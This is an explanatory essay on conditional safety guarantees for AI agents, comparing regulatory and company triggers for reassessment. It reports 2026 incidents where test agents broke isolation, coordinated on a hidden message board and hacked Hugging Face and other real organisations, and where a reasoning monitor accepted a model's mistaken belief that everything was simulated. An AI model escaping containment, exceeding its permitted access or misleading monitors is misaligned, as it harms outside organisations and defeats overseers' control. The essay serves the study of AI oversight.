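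Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a recent argument of this type. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which raises the same difficulty as proving that a list of scenarios is complete. The report lists among its limitations that capabilities may change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

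Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked from the report alone. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the report can find weak reasoning but cannot check whether a condition such as "the test machines are offline" is true.

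### Conditions that fail unnoticed

A conditional guarantee protects people only if somebody notices when a condition fails. Let q be the share of uses that take place while a condition has failed unnoticed. In the worst case all of these uses fail, so

overall failure rate ≤ e + q

If the coding agent has outside network access for three days a year without anyone knowing, and its work is spread evenly over the year, q is about 0.8%. The overall limit is then 0.9%, nine times the tested bound. Further testing can reduce e but not q.

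Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how long such a failure can last. Both happened during tests of models' hacking abilities, for which the companies had deliberately reduced the usual safeguards.

The agents at OpenAI were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but neither condition held. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Agents also reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board. They happened to erase it when they rebuilt the affected system, but they then restarted the tests, and the agents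 had a new board by 8 July.

A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. If a condition fails for 68 days in a year, q is about 19%, which makes a tested failure rate of 0.1% almost irrelevant.

OpenAI had tested the isolation before relying on it, but the agents then defeated it. This condition differs from most conditions in statistics because a capable agent may be able to reach its goal by breaking the conditions of its own guarantee, whereas a change in customs duty does not depend on the assistant's goal. When the agent can break a condition, a successful check last month is weaker evidence that the condition holds today.

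OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it improved the monitors' ability to detect these behaviours after studying the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the early signs in May.

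Anthropic's condition failed for a simpler reason, a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when the machines were in fact online. Models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed either.

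That review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in September. Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR, then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity. The false condition had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months.

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 0.004% of those reviewed. A bound of 0.1% per run would still have held by a wide margin, because it limits how often failures happen but not how severe they are. The rate may also have been much higher among the runs that really had internet access.

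The models' reactions did not make up for the false condition. One recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Another stopped when it realised the target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same record. The third, Claude Mythos 5, kept interpreting signs of the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but concluded after a fuller analysis that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

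Anthropic later tested whether new monitors that read the models' reasoning would have caught these incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated. A check on network access should therefore use evidence that the agent does not write, such as the result of an attempt to connect from inside the test machine.

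Anthropic had not anticipated this behaviour in its tests before release. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and showed signs of being both simulated and real. Its evaluators had not listed this situation, and the condition "no internet access" was supposed to make it harmless.

Both companies have since changed their conditions and checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks testers to verify isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run as it happens. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, because an instruction still makes sense if the machine turns out to be online. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most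 severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This can make q very small for failures that trigger an alert but does not change it for other failures.

*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents built on current systems will stay inside their test environments.

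### What laws and company policies fix in advance

Like the coding agent's owner, lawmakers and companies that set policies have to decide what to assess at the start and which later changes require a new assessment.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from a system's intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This duty does not at first cover uses that nobody could have foreseen, but providers must keep collecting data after release and use it to look for other risks. What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. After an AI agent published an attack on a stranger, other attacks of that kind became much easier to foresee.

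The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. The definition is aimed at changes to the system, so a new assessment may not be required when customers find a new use for an unchanged system.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, published in 2025, has a safety chapter that comes closer to a conditional guarantee. Developers who sign it write a report on why a model's risks are acceptable, and they update the report when they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. Such reasons include new tools, a material change in how people use the model or build it into products, and serious incidents. Developers generally also update the reports for their most capable models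 every six months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These two extra triggers concern new models, so neither requires an analysis before the next regular report if outsiders give an old model a new harness.

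Other companies have chosen different triggers. Under its first safety framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as releasing its weights, the numbers that define it. Computing power is easy to measure, but a new use of a model cannot set off a trigger based on it. A new use can set off a trigger based on deployment if the company itself makes the change.

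The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let the maker retrain software that reads medical scans so that it works with another scanner.

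The table applies each approach to the email connector, as if it covered the coding agent.

| Rule | Fixed beforehand | What reopens the assessment | Would the email connector reopen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Probably |
| EU code, safety chapter | Why the model's risks are acceptable | Reason to doubt that justification, or the passing of time | Only if it undermines the justification |
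| Anthropic's policy | Types of catastrophic risk and a reporting schedule | A significantly more capable or riskier model, or the passing of time | Not by itself |
| FDA plan | Permitted changes and the tests for each | A significant change outside the plan | Yes, unless the plan included it |

The FDA's approach is the most useful model for a guarantee about tools that do not exist yet. The company could approve in advance "any tool that only reads files inside the company, once the agent has completed 3,000 new tasks with it without a failure". This approval covers a class of tools without listing them and specifies the evidence each one needs. It works because the change is narrow, and nobody could write a comparable test for "any tool", since the test has to suit what the tool does.

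Triggers also need someone to apply them. Under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic judges whether a model is significantly more capable, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only in some cases. It has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision lets the rules keep up with the technology, but Anthropic can also use it to weaken its conditions. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in the company's new public roadmap are not hard commitments either.

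### The price of conditions

Conditions limit what a general-purpose system can do. A coding agent without outside access cannot look up documentation or download the software packages that many tasks need, so staff have to do that work. Exceptions ease these limits but make a condition harder to check. One test can check "no network", but checking "no network except this service" also requires confidence in the service.

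Renewal also takes a lot of testing and time. If the company adds one connector a month, and each requires 3,000 old tasks and 3,000 new ones, it has to run 72,000 tests a year and wait for the results. After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and suspended some training for several weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Such delays give a company with impatient customers or fast competitors a strong incentive to decide that a condition still holds.

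The issuer may also be unable to enforce its conditions. Anthropic could ask outside testers to accept new rules because it controls their access to unreleased models. A developer that serves a model online can also set terms and watch for some violations, but it cannot see every tool that customers connect. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, remove its safeguards or run it in a new harness, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

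For such models, the organisation that runs the finished product can better issue the guarantee. The model's developer could promise something about a specific version, and the retailer could include that promise among the assumptions of its own guarantee about refunds. This division follows the assume-guarantee idea, but it leaves out people who run agents on their own computers and have no reason to issue a guarantee to anyone.

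Finally, renewal may come only after harm has occurred. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents involving its models. The revision was reasonable, but it came too late to protect the organisations whose systems the models had already entered.

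The lag between new capabilities and new uses can leave time to renew a guarantee, but a schedule of three to six months would be too slow for a harness that spreads as fast as OpenClaw did. That schedule may be adequate when early failures are small and reversible, since staff can correct a few wrong refunds and then test the assistant again. When the first failure could be irreversible, the system has to block the new action until the tests are finished, even though this also delays safe uses.
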